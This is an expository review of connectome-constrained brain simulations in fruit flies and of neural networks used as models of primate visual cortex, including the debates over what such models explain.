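Researchers can turn a wiring map into a program and experiment on the program. The result is usually a connectome-constrained model, in which the measured map fixes the connections while the modellers assume or fit the other properties. The review *Connectomes* describes such a simulation as a twin of the wiring under assumed dynamics, rather than a twin of the living brain. The simulation's behaviour depends on both the map and what the modellers added, so anyone using it to learn about the brain has to find out which of the two was responsible for a given behaviour.

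Most of this work is on fruit flies. Their wiring maps are nearly complete, and experimenters can breed flies in which light switches a chosen type of neuron on or off, a technique called optogenetics. This lets experimenters test a simulation's predictions about a particular cell in a living fly.

### Training a fly's visual system to see motion

Lappalainen and colleagues asked whether knowing a circuit's wiring and function is enough to predict what each of its neurons does. They chose the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, where physiologists had already recorded from many of the cells.

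The team took the wiring from two pieces of fly brain that other researchers had photographed and traced. A fly's eye has several hundred small units in a hexagonal pattern, each with a nearly identical column of circuitry behind it. The team assumed the columns were exactly identical and copied the traced wiring across 721 of them, which gave 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections. They used data on the genes active in each cell type to decide which connections excite and which inhibit, and guessed for a few types that had no data.

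Each model neuron follows the equation for a resting neuron, with inputs added:

τ dV/dt = −V + E + Σs + e

As before, V is the neuron's voltage, E its resting voltage and τ its time constant. The signal from the light, e, goes only to the photoreceptors. Each *s* is the input from one other neuron:

s = α × σ × N × f

*N* is the number of synapses on the map, α is the strength of a single synapse, and σ is +1 if the connection excites and −1 if it inhibits. The other neuron's output, *f*, is zero until its voltage passes a threshold, then rises linearly with the voltage.

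The map does not show α, τ or E. The team assumed that all neurons of one type share the same τ and E, and that all connections from one type to another share the same α. This left 734 unknowns: 604 synapse strengths, 65 time constants and 65 resting voltages. The team counted one very large cell type twice because its branches in two layers behave separately. If they had known nothing about the wiring and had treated every neuron as different, a network of this size would have had more than two billion unknowns.

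They found values for the 734 numbers by training the model to estimate how fast and in which direction each part of the picture was moving in clips from a computer-animated film. An added network, the decoder, turned the activity of 34 of the cell types into these estimates. A training program repeatedly adjusted the 734 numbers and the decoder to reduce the error. The decoder received the activity at only one instant at a time, so the simulated fly neurons had to compare one moment with the next.

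The team trained 50 models in this way without using any recordings of neural activity. They then showed the models the kinds of flashes and moving edges that experimenters had shown to real flies, and compared the responses with the results of 26 earlier studies. Experiments had established whether 32 cell types respond more to light or to dark. The median prediction of the models was right for all 32, and the model that did best on the task was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion in particular directions and that the nine main cell types that feed them do not. Some predictions were wrong. For example, the best models predicted that Tm4 cells would respond to a small flash in the opposite way from real ones.

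The models also suggest how a T4 cell works. It receives fast excitation from one place in the visual field and slower inhibition from a place beside it. When an edge moves in one direction, the excitation arrives before the inhibition can cancel it. When the edge moves the other way, the two overlap and the cell hardly responds. This agrees with recordings from real T4 cells.

### Why the task mattered

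The earlier result with random, untrained values showed that the wiring and the signs are enough to predict most preferences for light or dark. Predicting direction preferences also requires training on the task. But training could not make up for a poor map. When Lappalainen and colleagues gave the models only the connections between cell types, not those between individual cells, the trained models predicted neural activity poorly.

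Even together, the full map and the task did not always produce a correct model. One kind of T4 cell, T4c, responds to upward motion. In some of the 50 models T4c preferred upward motion, in others downward, and in the rest it had no preference. The upward group had the lowest average error on the task, at 5.297, but the downward group's error was less than half a per cent higher, at 5.316. In the downward models, two types of cell that inhibit T4c had swapped their preferences for light and dark. An experimenter who recorded from T4c alone could rule out the wrong models, and the remaining ones would also predict the two inhibitory types correctly.

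The method relies on someone knowing what the circuit is for. The researchers knew before they used the map that the circuit detects motion, which is an answer to Marr's question about what a system computes and why. For much of the brain, nobody could describe the task precisely enough to train a model on it. The comparison with 26 studies also tested the models only against results that were already known. Their prediction that a little-studied cell type called TmY3 detects motion by a separate route is riskier, and would be better evidence if it held up.

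### A whole brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons, nearly the whole central brain of the fly, without training the model. Every simulated neuron follows the same simple rules. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts. When another neuron fires, the voltage moves up or down in proportion to the number of synapses between the two, then drifts back. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets.

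The researchers took nearly all the constants from earlier work on flies and set only one themselves, the effect of a single synapse. With the value they chose, a single spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 excitatory synapses at once, so several spikes usually have to add up.

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the model and tracked MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest part of the proboscis. MN9 fired in every simulation, but in only 1 of 100 after they randomly shuffled the connection strengths. This is strong evidence that the result came from the fly's wiring and not from the general properties of a large network.

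The researchers also tested predictions in living flies. They activated 106 cell types in the model, one at a time, and predicted that 11 of them would make the fly extend its proboscis. When they used light to activate the same types in real flies, 10 of those 11 did so, as did 4 of the other 95. The predictions were therefore right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. Predicting no effect for every type would have been right for 87 per cent, so the 10 correct predictions out of 11 are more impressive than the overall figure.

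The most informative predictions are ones that a person reading the map would probably have got wrong. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to aBN1, a neuron that helps to trigger grooming. One group makes 103 synapses with it and the other 78, so one might expect both to activate it. In the simulation, only the group with 103 synapses did so strongly, and recordings from real flies confirmed this. The group with 78 synapses also excites three neurons that appear to inhibit aBN1, which may explain the difference. When Shiu and colleagues silenced these three neurons in the model, that group could activate aBN1 too, but they had not yet tried this in flies.

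The model also predicted that certain taste neurons that respond to low concentrations of salt would discourage feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. Earlier work had led researchers to believe that these neurons attract flies, but experiments confirmed both parts of the model's prediction.

Of 164 predictions, 91 per cent agreed with experiments, or 84 per cent if the test of 106 cell types is excluded. Some failures had obvious causes. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. In a real brain, where many neurons fire all the time, a cell can trigger a movement by silencing another cell that was suppressing the movement. The model missed a feeding neuron that may work this way. It also missed one that seems to act through neuropeptides, which do not appear on a wiring map.

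Using this model still required knowledge of a task. Shiu and colleagues chose feeding and grooming because both behaviours have well-identified inputs and outputs. For feeding, they knew which neurons detect sugar and which one lifts the proboscis. They used this knowledge to decide what to stimulate and what to watch, whereas Lappalainen and colleagues used knowledge of the function to set their model's properties. Shiu and colleagues' approach is likely to work best where a fairly short route connects a sense organ to a muscle.

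### Walking and the sense of direction

Many animals can make walking movements without signals from the brain, so physiologists have long supposed that the spinal cord, or its equivalent in insects, contains a circuit that turns a steady command into a rhythm. Nobody had identified this circuit in any animal. In The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026), Bing Brunton of the University of Washington recalls telling her colleague John Tuthill that his suggestion to look for the circuit by simulating the fly's nerve cord was a terrible idea that would never work.

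In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) simulate 4,604 neurons using a connectome, or wiring map. Each neuron has four properties that the map does not show, such as its firing threshold. The team drew values for these properties at random from plausible ranges, rather than measuring or training them, and repeated each simulation many times. They reasoned that a result that keeps appearing does not depend on the exact values.

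In the model, the team sent a steady signal into each of 933 neurons that carry excitatory commands down from the brain. Only 37 produced a clearly rhythmic response in the neurons that move the front leg. One type, DNg100, did so especially reliably, and experimenters already knew it could make even a headless fly walk. To find the source of the rhythm, the team silenced neurons one after another, leaving each one out if the rhythm continued and putting it back if the rhythm stopped. In 62 per cent of 1,024 attempts, the same three neurons remained.

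Two of these neurons, E1 and E2, are excitatory, and the third, I1, is inhibitory. DNg100 excites E1, which excites E2, which excites I1. After a short delay, I1 inhibits both E1 and E2. When E2 stops firing, I1 loses its input and stops firing too, so E1 can start the cycle again.

The circuit needs two excitatory neurons to keep its oscillation from dying away. In the earlier pair, where A excites B and B inhibits A, the oscillation shrinks over time. It no longer shrinks if A also excites itself with a strength of 2. Fly neurons rarely make synapses onto themselves, but two neurons that excite each other can have the same effect.

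The team confirmed two predictions in headless flies. Stimulating DNg100 more strongly made the legs step faster, and stimulating DNb08, a type whose function nobody had studied, made the legs move rhythmically, as if searching for the ground. The team could not yet test its main prediction, that silencing E1 or E2 would stop the rhythm DNg100 produces, because no one had bred flies in which light affects only those cells. Another group traced connections from the neurons that command walking and found a circuit of five neurons, which includes only one of the first team's three. The overlap suggests that both groups found parts of a larger circuit. The traced circuit also includes connections that might coordinate the left and right legs, which the simulation failed to do.

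The three-neuron circuit is far easier to understand than the full simulation, but its rhythm doesn't get faster when the command is stronger, as it does in the full simulation and in real flies. Removing neurons also has the same weakness as lesions. I1 is essential to the small circuit, yet silencing it in the full simulation changes little because other inhibitory neurons take over.

A simulation of the fly's sense of direction falls between the trained and untrained models. A small circuit in the fly's brain tracks which way the animal is heading. The standard theory of this circuit seems to require very precise wiring, but the measured wiring is irregular. Duan, Dong and Fiete (2025), in *From Synapses to Dynamics*, kept the irregular wiring and adjusted the unknown properties by cell type instead of for each neuron and synapse separately. The resulting network could hold a heading and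 update it correctly as the simulated fly turned. This shows that the real wiring can work as a compass with a small amount of tuning. It is weaker evidence that the wiring determines this function, because the researchers tuned the network until it behaved like a compass.

### How many neurons to record

In the visual model, a recording from one cell type could rule out wrong versions of the whole circuit. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, worked out when this should be possible in general. They paired an artificial network that stands for the brain, the teacher, with a second network, the student. The student has exactly the teacher's wiring but not the right values for its neurons' properties, such as how strongly each responds to its input. They adjusted the student until it matched the activity of a few of the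 teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also matched the rest.

The student needed only a small number of recorded neurons to predict the others well above chance. That number depended on the dimensionality of the activity, which is roughly the number of separate patterns needed to describe what all the neurons are doing, and not on the size of the network. In the fly's compass, for instance, many neurons take part but a single angle summarises most of their activity. A student without the teacher's wiring could match the recorded neurons and still fail on the others. The theory also indicates which neurons to record first. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar tried the theory on teachers with real wiring, from the compass and from a circuit that controls movement in fly larvae.

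If the result carries over to living brains, the number of neurons researchers need to record from would vary greatly between animals. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates about 30 reliable dimensions in recordings from the worm *C. elegans* and hundreds in the zebrafish. The estimates for the mouse range from about 10,000 to about a million. These are extrapolations, because the measured dimensionality keeps growing as researchers record from more neurons. A few dozen well-chosen neurons might therefore be enough for a worm, while a mouse could require more than anyone can record from at once.

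Lappalainen and colleagues ran a related test that used a task instead of recordings. They built networks that read handwritten digits, treated each as a brain with a known wiring map, and trained a copy with the same connections to do the same task. When neurons had only 10 per cent of the possible connections, activity in the copy had a median correlation of 0.85 with activity in the original. With 80 per cent of the possible connections, the correlation fell to 0.38, presumably because a densely connected network has many more ways of doing the task. But if the copy also started with rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 however dense the wiring. The result for sparse networks is encouraging because neurons in real brains connect to only a small fraction of the others.

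In both tests, the student has the same equations as the teacher, and only the values in them are unknown. Experimenters cannot assume this about a real brain. Their model may have the wrong equations or leave out whole routes of communication, and more recordings would not fix either problem. That may be why Randi and colleagues' fitted model of the worm still did poorly.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

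In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, then walks on and eats. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the brain was Shiu and colleagues' model, which the team connected to Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model and to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of the fly's body. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the brain model, is Eon's head of engineering.

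Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the virtual world to the matching sensory neurons, updates the simulated brain, and reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body. These commands set the speed, steer, or start grooming or feeding. Separate controllers, which other researchers had trained to imitate real flies, turn the commands into leg movements. Eon compares this to predicting where a car will go from the steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine.

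The comparison fairly describes what the video can and cannot show. The simulated brain has some influence on when the fly walks, turns, grooms or eats, but the realistic stepping comes from the controllers. Eon acknowledged this and other limits. A real fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands from the brain, but the program used only a handful, and Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The visual system was somewhat "decorative", because it had little effect on what the fly did. The model had no hunger or hormones, and it could not learn. Eon wrote that the result did not prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does. Shiu also said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the simulation was not "a full blown copy of a fly".

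Brunton and Tuthill replied with a demonstration. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and no legs, to a simulated fly body and trained the combination to walk. It walked very much like a real fly.

The fly body had 148 signals reporting the positions and movements of its legs and trunk. The team mixed these at random and fed them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of what each neuron normally detects. Activity then spread through the worm's connections, whose strengths came from the map and never changed. The team added an artificial network, the decoder, to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 motors in the fly's legs. They trained only the decoder, using deep reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and gradually adopts those that earn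 more reward. The decoder earned reward for making the body move like a recorded fly.

Suppose one leg is swinging forward. The sensors register its position, the random mixing spreads the signal over the sensory neurons, and the motor neurons produce a pattern of activity. This pattern differs from the one produced when the foot is on the ground, and the decoder only has to learn which forces should follow each pattern. The worm's wiring is useful simply because it turns different leg positions into different patterns. Brunton and colleagues think a network with random connections would do this equally well.

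The sphinx shows that reproducing a behaviour is not sufficient for understanding it. Anyone who judged the model by watching it walk would conclude that it was a good model of a fly, but it contains no fly neurons. It also shows why it matters where in a model the training happens. The decoder in the visual model was limited to a single instant and could not detect motion, so the team could learn something from how the fly neurons did it. They could not learn this from the sphinx, because its decoder could do everything needed to produce the walking.

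The demonstration applies less directly to Eon's fly than it may seem. According to The Transmitter, Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the pieces together, but Eon says it connected the brain to the body by hand and borrowed controllers that had learned to walk by imitation. In both accounts, the learned part produces the walking. Srinivas Turaga, one of the researchers behind the visual model, said that a random network attached to the same body might also produce walking, and that Eon had not published enough detail to tell whether its brain model did better.

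eLife published *The digital sphinx* with comments from three reviewers, who agreed with its warning but had reservations about its evidence. The most serious reservation is that Brunton and colleagues argue that the worm's wiring contributes nothing specific, but never ran the obvious test of randomly shuffling it, as Shiu and colleagues did with the fly's. Two reviewers pointed out that worms crawl by making rhythmic waves. The decoder may have been using a real rhythm-making circuit, in which case the model would not be quite as meaningless as Brunton and colleagues say. One of the two also doubted that the method would work as easily for behaviours that are not rhythmic, such as navigating by sight.

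The same reviewer asked how the team could have discovered that their model was useless if they had not known from the start. They might have found out by shuffling the wiring or testing predictions about particular cells, but not by watching the model walk. Shiu and colleagues' model fails when its connections are scrambled, and most of its predictions about named neurons hold in living flies. The sphinx makes no such predictions to test. Brunton and Tuthill do not oppose simulating connectomes, since they also led the work on the walking circuit, where they trained nothing and checked the results in flies.

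### Detail without a task, and tasks without detail

The largest simulation projects were much more ambitious than the work on flies. Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne in 2005 to simulate brain tissue in as much biological detail as possible. In the project's best-known result, published in 2015, Markram and colleagues simulated about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Each neuron had realistic branches and electrical properties, and the team distinguished 207 types of neuron by shape and firing pattern.

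Nobody had mapped the connections in that piece of tissue, so the team recorded and traced a sample of neurons and filled the simulated volume with neurons based on them. They placed synapses where the branches came close together, then removed some until the numbers matched measurements. The wiring was therefore a statistical estimate, unlike the wiring in the fly models.

The simulated tissue reproduced the results of several experiments that the team had not used to tune it. It could also switch between synchronised bursts and more irregular activity, depending partly on the level of calcium around the cells. This is a finding about how cortical tissue behaves, but the model did not perform a task, such as recognising an object or guiding a whisker, and nobody could say from its activity what computation the tissue performs for a rat. A model like this can show where a large collection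 of measurements fits together and where it does not, which is more useful to people who study cells and synapses than to someone who wants to know what the circuit is for.

The Human Brain Project aimed to extend such simulations to the whole human brain. The European Union supported it from 2013 to 2023 at a cost of about 600 million euros, and Markram was its first leader. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its management and narrow focus, after its leaders had removed much of the research on cognition from the core plan. After a reorganisation, simulating a whole human brain was no longer the central goal. By 2023 the project had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, an online platform for sharing data and models, and computers whose chips imitate networks of neurons. It had also supported models of the brains of individual epilepsy patients,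 which doctors were testing as an aid to planning surgery. Those models reduce each brain region to a few equations and were closer to practical use than the far more detailed simulations.

It had not produced a simulated human brain, and neither had Blue Brain, despite Markram's promise. One of the reviewers of *The digital sphinx* calls Blue Brain a failure and takes it as a warning that adding biological detail does not necessarily bring deeper insight. Blue Brain did fail to deliver what Markram promised, but it achieved a good deal in assembling what was known about a small piece of cortex. It does not settle whether a detailed model would explain more if its wiring were measured and it had a task to perform.

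Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada started from the opposite end. In 2012 they presented Spaun, a model with 2.5 million neurons, all much simpler than Blue Brain's. It sees small images through a single eye and answers by drawing with a simulated arm. Without any change to the model between tasks, it can do eight things:

- copy a handwritten digit in the same style
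- recognise a digit
- learn by trial and error which of several choices pays best
- repeat a list of digits from memory
- count on from a given number
- answer questions about a list
- pick up a simple rule from examples
- complete a pattern like those in intelligence tests

Eliasmith's team decided what each group of neurons in Spaun should compute and then calculated connection strengths that would make it do so, rather than measuring the connections or copying them from a map. They arranged the groups to correspond to areas of the human brain, such as the visual cortex and the basal ganglia, a set of structures that help to select actions. Spaun is close to what Newell asked for in 1973, a single program that does many small tasks. The team can explain how it does each one because they designed the procedure.

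That is also its main weakness as an account of the brain. Spaun shows one way neurons could do these eight things, but people may do them differently. Some of its behaviour resembles that of people, such as remembering the first and last items better than those in the middle when it repeats a list. But quite different models of memory make the same pattern of errors, so the match is only weak evidence that people use the procedure Eliasmith and colleagues built in.

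## Networks trained on tasks or on brain recordings

Eliasmith's team designed the procedure behind each of Spaun's abilities, so Spaun could not reveal a procedure that nobody had thought of. Researchers can instead let a network learn a procedure by training it on a task, then check whether its units behave like neurons. Or they can skip the task and train the network to reproduce brain recordings. Both methods have produced good predictions of activity in the visual system, but neuroscientists disagree about how much those predictions explain.

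### Training a network to recognise objects

When a monkey or a person looks at an object, signals pass from the primary visual cortex (V1) through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Activity in IT indicates what the object is even if it has turned, moved or changed size. But for a long time nobody could predict very well how an IT neuron would respond to a new picture.

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in inferior temporal cortex (IT) and 128 in visual area V4 while two macaques looked at thousands of pictures of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. The objects varied in position, size and angle, and appeared on randomly chosen backgrounds that gave no clue to what the objects were.

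They used convolutional networks as models. The first layer of such a network detects the same small patterns at every point of a picture, the next layer detects patterns among those patterns, and so on. Each layer adds up weighted inputs, applies a threshold and pools neighbouring responses. It also normalises them, much as Heeger proposed that V1 does.

The team generated thousands of small networks with different settings. Those that were better at sorting the pictures into the eight categories also tended to predict IT better. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.55 among networks with random settings and 0.78 among networks that a search had selected for good recognition. The best networks selected for recognition predicted IT as well as networks selected for predicting IT.

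This suggested that a better recogniser could be a better model of IT. Yamins and colleagues therefore built a larger network, with four layers, using different objects and backgrounds from those the monkeys saw. It recognised objects about as well as people do. Its top layer predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variation in responses at a typical IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below predicted 51.7 per cent in V4, although they had not used V4 recordings to design the network.

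To test whether category information alone could predict neural responses as well as the network did, the team used a hypothetical model with perfect access to the category labels, like the oracle models that Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe. The model predicted IT responses better than chance but much less well than the network, and it explained almost nothing in V4.

The result is evidence about Marr's computational level, because it suggests that neurons in V4 and IT respond as they do partly because such responses are useful for recognising objects. Researchers have since asked the same question about other areas. *STSBench* (2026) describes how Patrick Mineault and colleagues compared networks as models of the dorsal stream, a pathway that includes areas sensitive to motion. They trained some networks to recognise actions and others to estimate the viewer's own movement, and concluded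 that the dorsal stream is optimised for estimating self-motion. This conclusion can only apply to the tasks researchers have tried. Networks that learn from unlabelled pictures also predict IT well, and *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* acknowledges that this makes the case for object recognition less clear than it was in 2014.

### How to score a fit

No single unit in these networks has to stand for a particular neuron. For each recording site, researchers use linear regression to find the weighted mixture of units that best matches the site's responses to one set of pictures:

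ŷ(*x*) = *w*₁*f*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*x*) + … + *b*

Here ŷ(*x*) is the predicted response to picture *x*, each *f* is the activity of one unit, each *w* is that unit's weight, and *b* is a constant. The researchers then fix the weights and predict the site's responses to new pictures.

Suppose a site fires an average of 4, 6, 10 and 12 spikes in response to four new pictures, and the mixture predicts 7, 5, 11 and 9. The correlation between the two lists is 0.71. Its square, 0.5, is the share of the variance that the predictions explain.

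Even a perfect model would score less than 1, because a neuron's response varies even when the input is the same. The variance of the four averages is 10. Suppose each is an average over ten showings, and responses to any one picture have a variance of 20 between showings. This variation then contributes 20/10 = 2 to the variance of the averages, which leaves 8, or 80 per cent, for a model to explain. Researchers call this 80 per cent limit the noise ceiling. This model therefore explains 0.5/0.8 = 62.5 per cent of the explainable variance.

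Some researchers report the correlation rather than its square, which makes the same fit look better. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to explaining 49 per cent of the variance.

The score also depends on the regression. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, compared more than 600 networks with eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. Of the changes they tried, fitting the regression to more pictures improved the predictions most. Replacing the ordinary regression with a more flexible one raised the average correlation for one large set of monkey recordings from 0.80 to 0.85, without changing the network. A low score may therefore result from too few recordings, and a small difference between two networks' scores may be weak evidence of which is more like a brain.

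Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement is that the parts of a model correspond to real parts, and a high score from the ordinary regression does not establish that they do. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) defend this kind of modelling in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, but they point out that the regression lets any unit help to explain any neuron. One unit might account for thousands of neurons, or an early layer of the network might account for a late visual area.

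### Better recognition without better prediction

For a few years after 2014, engineers improving recognition networks for their own purposes also gave neuroscientists better models of vision. Then Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested 135 networks against recordings from the IT cortex of two monkeys. They found that networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, now tended to predict the neurons less well.

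In these recordings, the monkeys had looked at many points of the same picture, so the team could map which parts of it activated the neurons. These were faces, other objects and things that usually go with faces. In the most accurate networks, the units that best fitted the neurons responded strongly to the background instead.

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, from some of the same researchers, places the turning point at about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet for one widely used set of IT recordings. Networks at that level explained about half of the variance. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperforms people on a version of ImageNet, predicted IT no better than a small 2019 network.

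Linsley and colleagues suspected that accurate networks succeed by using clues in internet photographs, such as backgrounds and watermarks, that matter less to primates. To test this, they trained six networks to recognise objects while also relying on the parts of pictures that players of an online game had highlighted as helpful for a computer to recognise the object. These networks predicted the activity of neurons at all three recording locations significantly better than the best ordinary network. This is good evidence for their explanation, and it suggests that how engineers train networks is a bigger problem than how they connect them.

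Other researchers have found that the predictions level off but do not get worse. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 networks under controlled conditions, varying their size and the number of pictures they learned from. They summarised the results in two curves:

match with behaviour = 1 − 1.4 *C*^(−0.06)

match with neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 *C*^(−0.16)

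*C* is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, and a perfect match is 1. The match with behaviour, which compares the network's confusions between objects with those of primates, keeps improving, but halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computation. The match with neurons never rises above 0.48, however long the training. If these curves hold, networks of this type could eventually make the same mistakes as a monkey while their match with its neurons remains no higher than 0.48. They would then reproduce a function without reproducing the way the brain performs it.

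The 2026 study found the same levelling off in human brain scans and in recordings from outside the skull. More accurate networks still tended to predict brain activity better, but the gains became very small among the best ones. On the evidence as of late 2026, further progress at recognition helps neuroscientists little, and it is less clear that it does harm. The studies may disagree because Linsley and colleagues tested finished networks built by engineers, which differ in many ways, and looked only at IT, while Gokce and colleagues averaged over several areas and kinds of recording.

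Gokce and colleagues also trained networks partly on brain recordings. For one typical network, this raised the average correlation from 0.529 to 0.535 and lowered recognition accuracy from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent.

Results for V1 favour the view that neuroscientists should describe what neurons do before building models of them. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) confirms earlier findings that hand-made filters, which respond to edges of a particular angle and fineness, predict V1 responses substantially better than trained networks do. Networks trained to recognise objects predict V1 only modestly better than networks with random connections. Physiologists knew how to design the filters because Hubel and Wiesel had recorded from V1 and described how its neurons respond. Nobody has as good a description of V4 or IT, and trained networks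 predict responses in those areas better than any hand-made model does.

### Bowers's objections and the replies

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues think that these scores are poor evidence that a network sees as people do. Their argument in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022) runs roughly as follows:

1. The scores come from collections of pictures in which many properties vary together. Things with the shape of a cat, for example, usually have fur.
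2. A network that relies on texture can therefore predict the responses of neurons that rely on shape.
3. So a good score does not show that the network and the brain use the same properties.
4. To find out whether they do, researchers have to vary one property at a time, as psychologists do in experiments.

A neuron and a unit in a network may match by accident, as some of the microprocessor's transistors matched the brightness of the screen. Experiments that vary one property at a time can expose such accidents, and networks often fail these tests. People shown a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin see a cat, but a standard network classifies it as an elephant. Bowers's group trained networks on pictures in which a single pixel indicated the category, and the networks learned to rely on the pixel and largely ignored the object. Bowers and colleagues concluded that networks account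 for almost none of what psychologists have discovered about vision.

Matthew Cobb, a historian of science, objects more bluntly in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". This is true, but every model leaves something out, and the objection is serious only if the missing details affect how the brain does the task.

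Doerig and colleagues answer objections of this kind with the philosopher Imre Lakatos's idea that scientists work within research programmes. Each programme has a core of assumptions that scientists do not test directly and a surrounding belt of hypotheses that they do. For example, when a planet strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and looked for another planet pulling on it. For Doerig and colleagues, the core assumption is that artificial neural networks are the best means of understanding the brain's computations. If a network mistakes a cat for an elephant, the error refutes the hypothesis that people see the way that network does, and gives researchers a clue about what the next network needs. In their view, researchers should abandon the approach only if it stops producing new ideas and successful predictions.

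Tal Golan and colleagues, replying directly to Bowers, similarly described networks as a language for stating hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis. James DiCarlo, the senior researcher on the 2014 study, and his colleagues complained that Bowers had offered no alternative model. They would rather add more comparisons with human behaviour to the public tests used to rank networks.

These replies defend building networks well, but they do not defend the scores, and Doerig and colleagues hardly try to. They criticise the "computational opportunism" of comparing engineers' networks with brains without a clear hypothesis. The networks that Linsley and colleagues trained on people's highlighting are the kind of progress Doerig and colleagues hope for, since a mismatch led to a theory about its cause, which led to a better model. The weakness of their position is that almost any failure can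 count as a clue. Lakatos's standard requires somebody to judge when the clues have stopped leading to progress, and people inside a research programme are poorly placed to do that.

Doerig and colleagues also argue that a running model is necessary. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. The rules are simple, but the only general way to find out what a starting pattern will lead to is to run it. Doerig and colleagues think the same is true of large networks and probably of brains. If so, nobody will work out on paper how the visual cortex recognises a face. But people can still learn facts that let them predict some of what such a system will do without running it. For example, a five-cell pattern called the glider moves one square diagonally every four steps, so on an otherwise empty grid it will be 250 squares further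 along the diagonal after a thousand steps. Explanations of the brain might include many facts of this sort, even if researchers need simulations to discover them.

A network can also be useful to neuroscientists without being a full model of vision. Damage to the perirhinal cortex, in the inner part of the temporal lobe, seemed to impair some kinds of visual judgement in people, but monkeys with surgical lesions there performed normally, so researchers disagreed about whether the area has any part in perception. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* (2023) reports that, on the monkeys' tasks, a recognition network whose layers predict V4 and IT well performed similarly to monkeys both with and without lesions. This suggests that the visual cortex could do those tasks unaided, so the lesioned monkeys' success was not evidence against a role for the perirhinal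 cortex in harder ones. The lesion data alone could not have shown this, because researchers had no way to measure how much each task demanded of the visual cortex.

### The case for fitting large models to recordings

Networks trained on tasks depend on someone's guess about what a brain area is for. Eva Dyer and Blake Richards propose a way around this in The Transmitter's *Accepting “the bitter lesson” and embracing the brain’s complexity* (2025). They would train very large models on recordings from many laboratories, animals and tasks. Their reasoning is:

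1. Neural activity depends on context and past experience, involves many neurons at once, and differs between species and tasks.
2. No experiment can control everything that matters, so an analysis of one experiment is unlikely to hold elsewhere.
3. In artificial intelligence, general methods that improve with more data and computation have usually beaten methods that experts designed for a particular problem. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist, called this "the bitter lesson" in 2019.
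4. There is no apparent reason why neural data should be an exception.
5. Neuroscientists should therefore pool their recordings and train large general models on them.

This would require shared archives, far more computing power than one laboratory can afford, and professional engineers. Dyer and Richards hope the models would improve brain implants and treatments and reveal principles of brain function shared across species. They point to AlphaFold, which predicts the folded shapes of proteins, as an example of what the approach can achieve.

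The third step is about what works best in engineering. Sutton also said that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. Accepting all of this means giving up the kind of understanding that Chirimuuta and de Regt describe, in which a person can reason with the theory. Dyer and Richards quote Sutton's remark with approval but also expect to uncover principles, and it isn't obvious that the two positions are compatible. AlphaFold is also an easier case than the brain, because its makers could check each prediction against a measured structure, whereas neuroscientists do not agree on what a complete answer about a brain would look like.

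Dyer and Richards acknowledge that their colleagues disagree about how to do this and what they would learn from it. They asked nine experts what large-scale AI could do for neuroscience, what prevents an AlphaFold for the brain, and where scale will stop helping.

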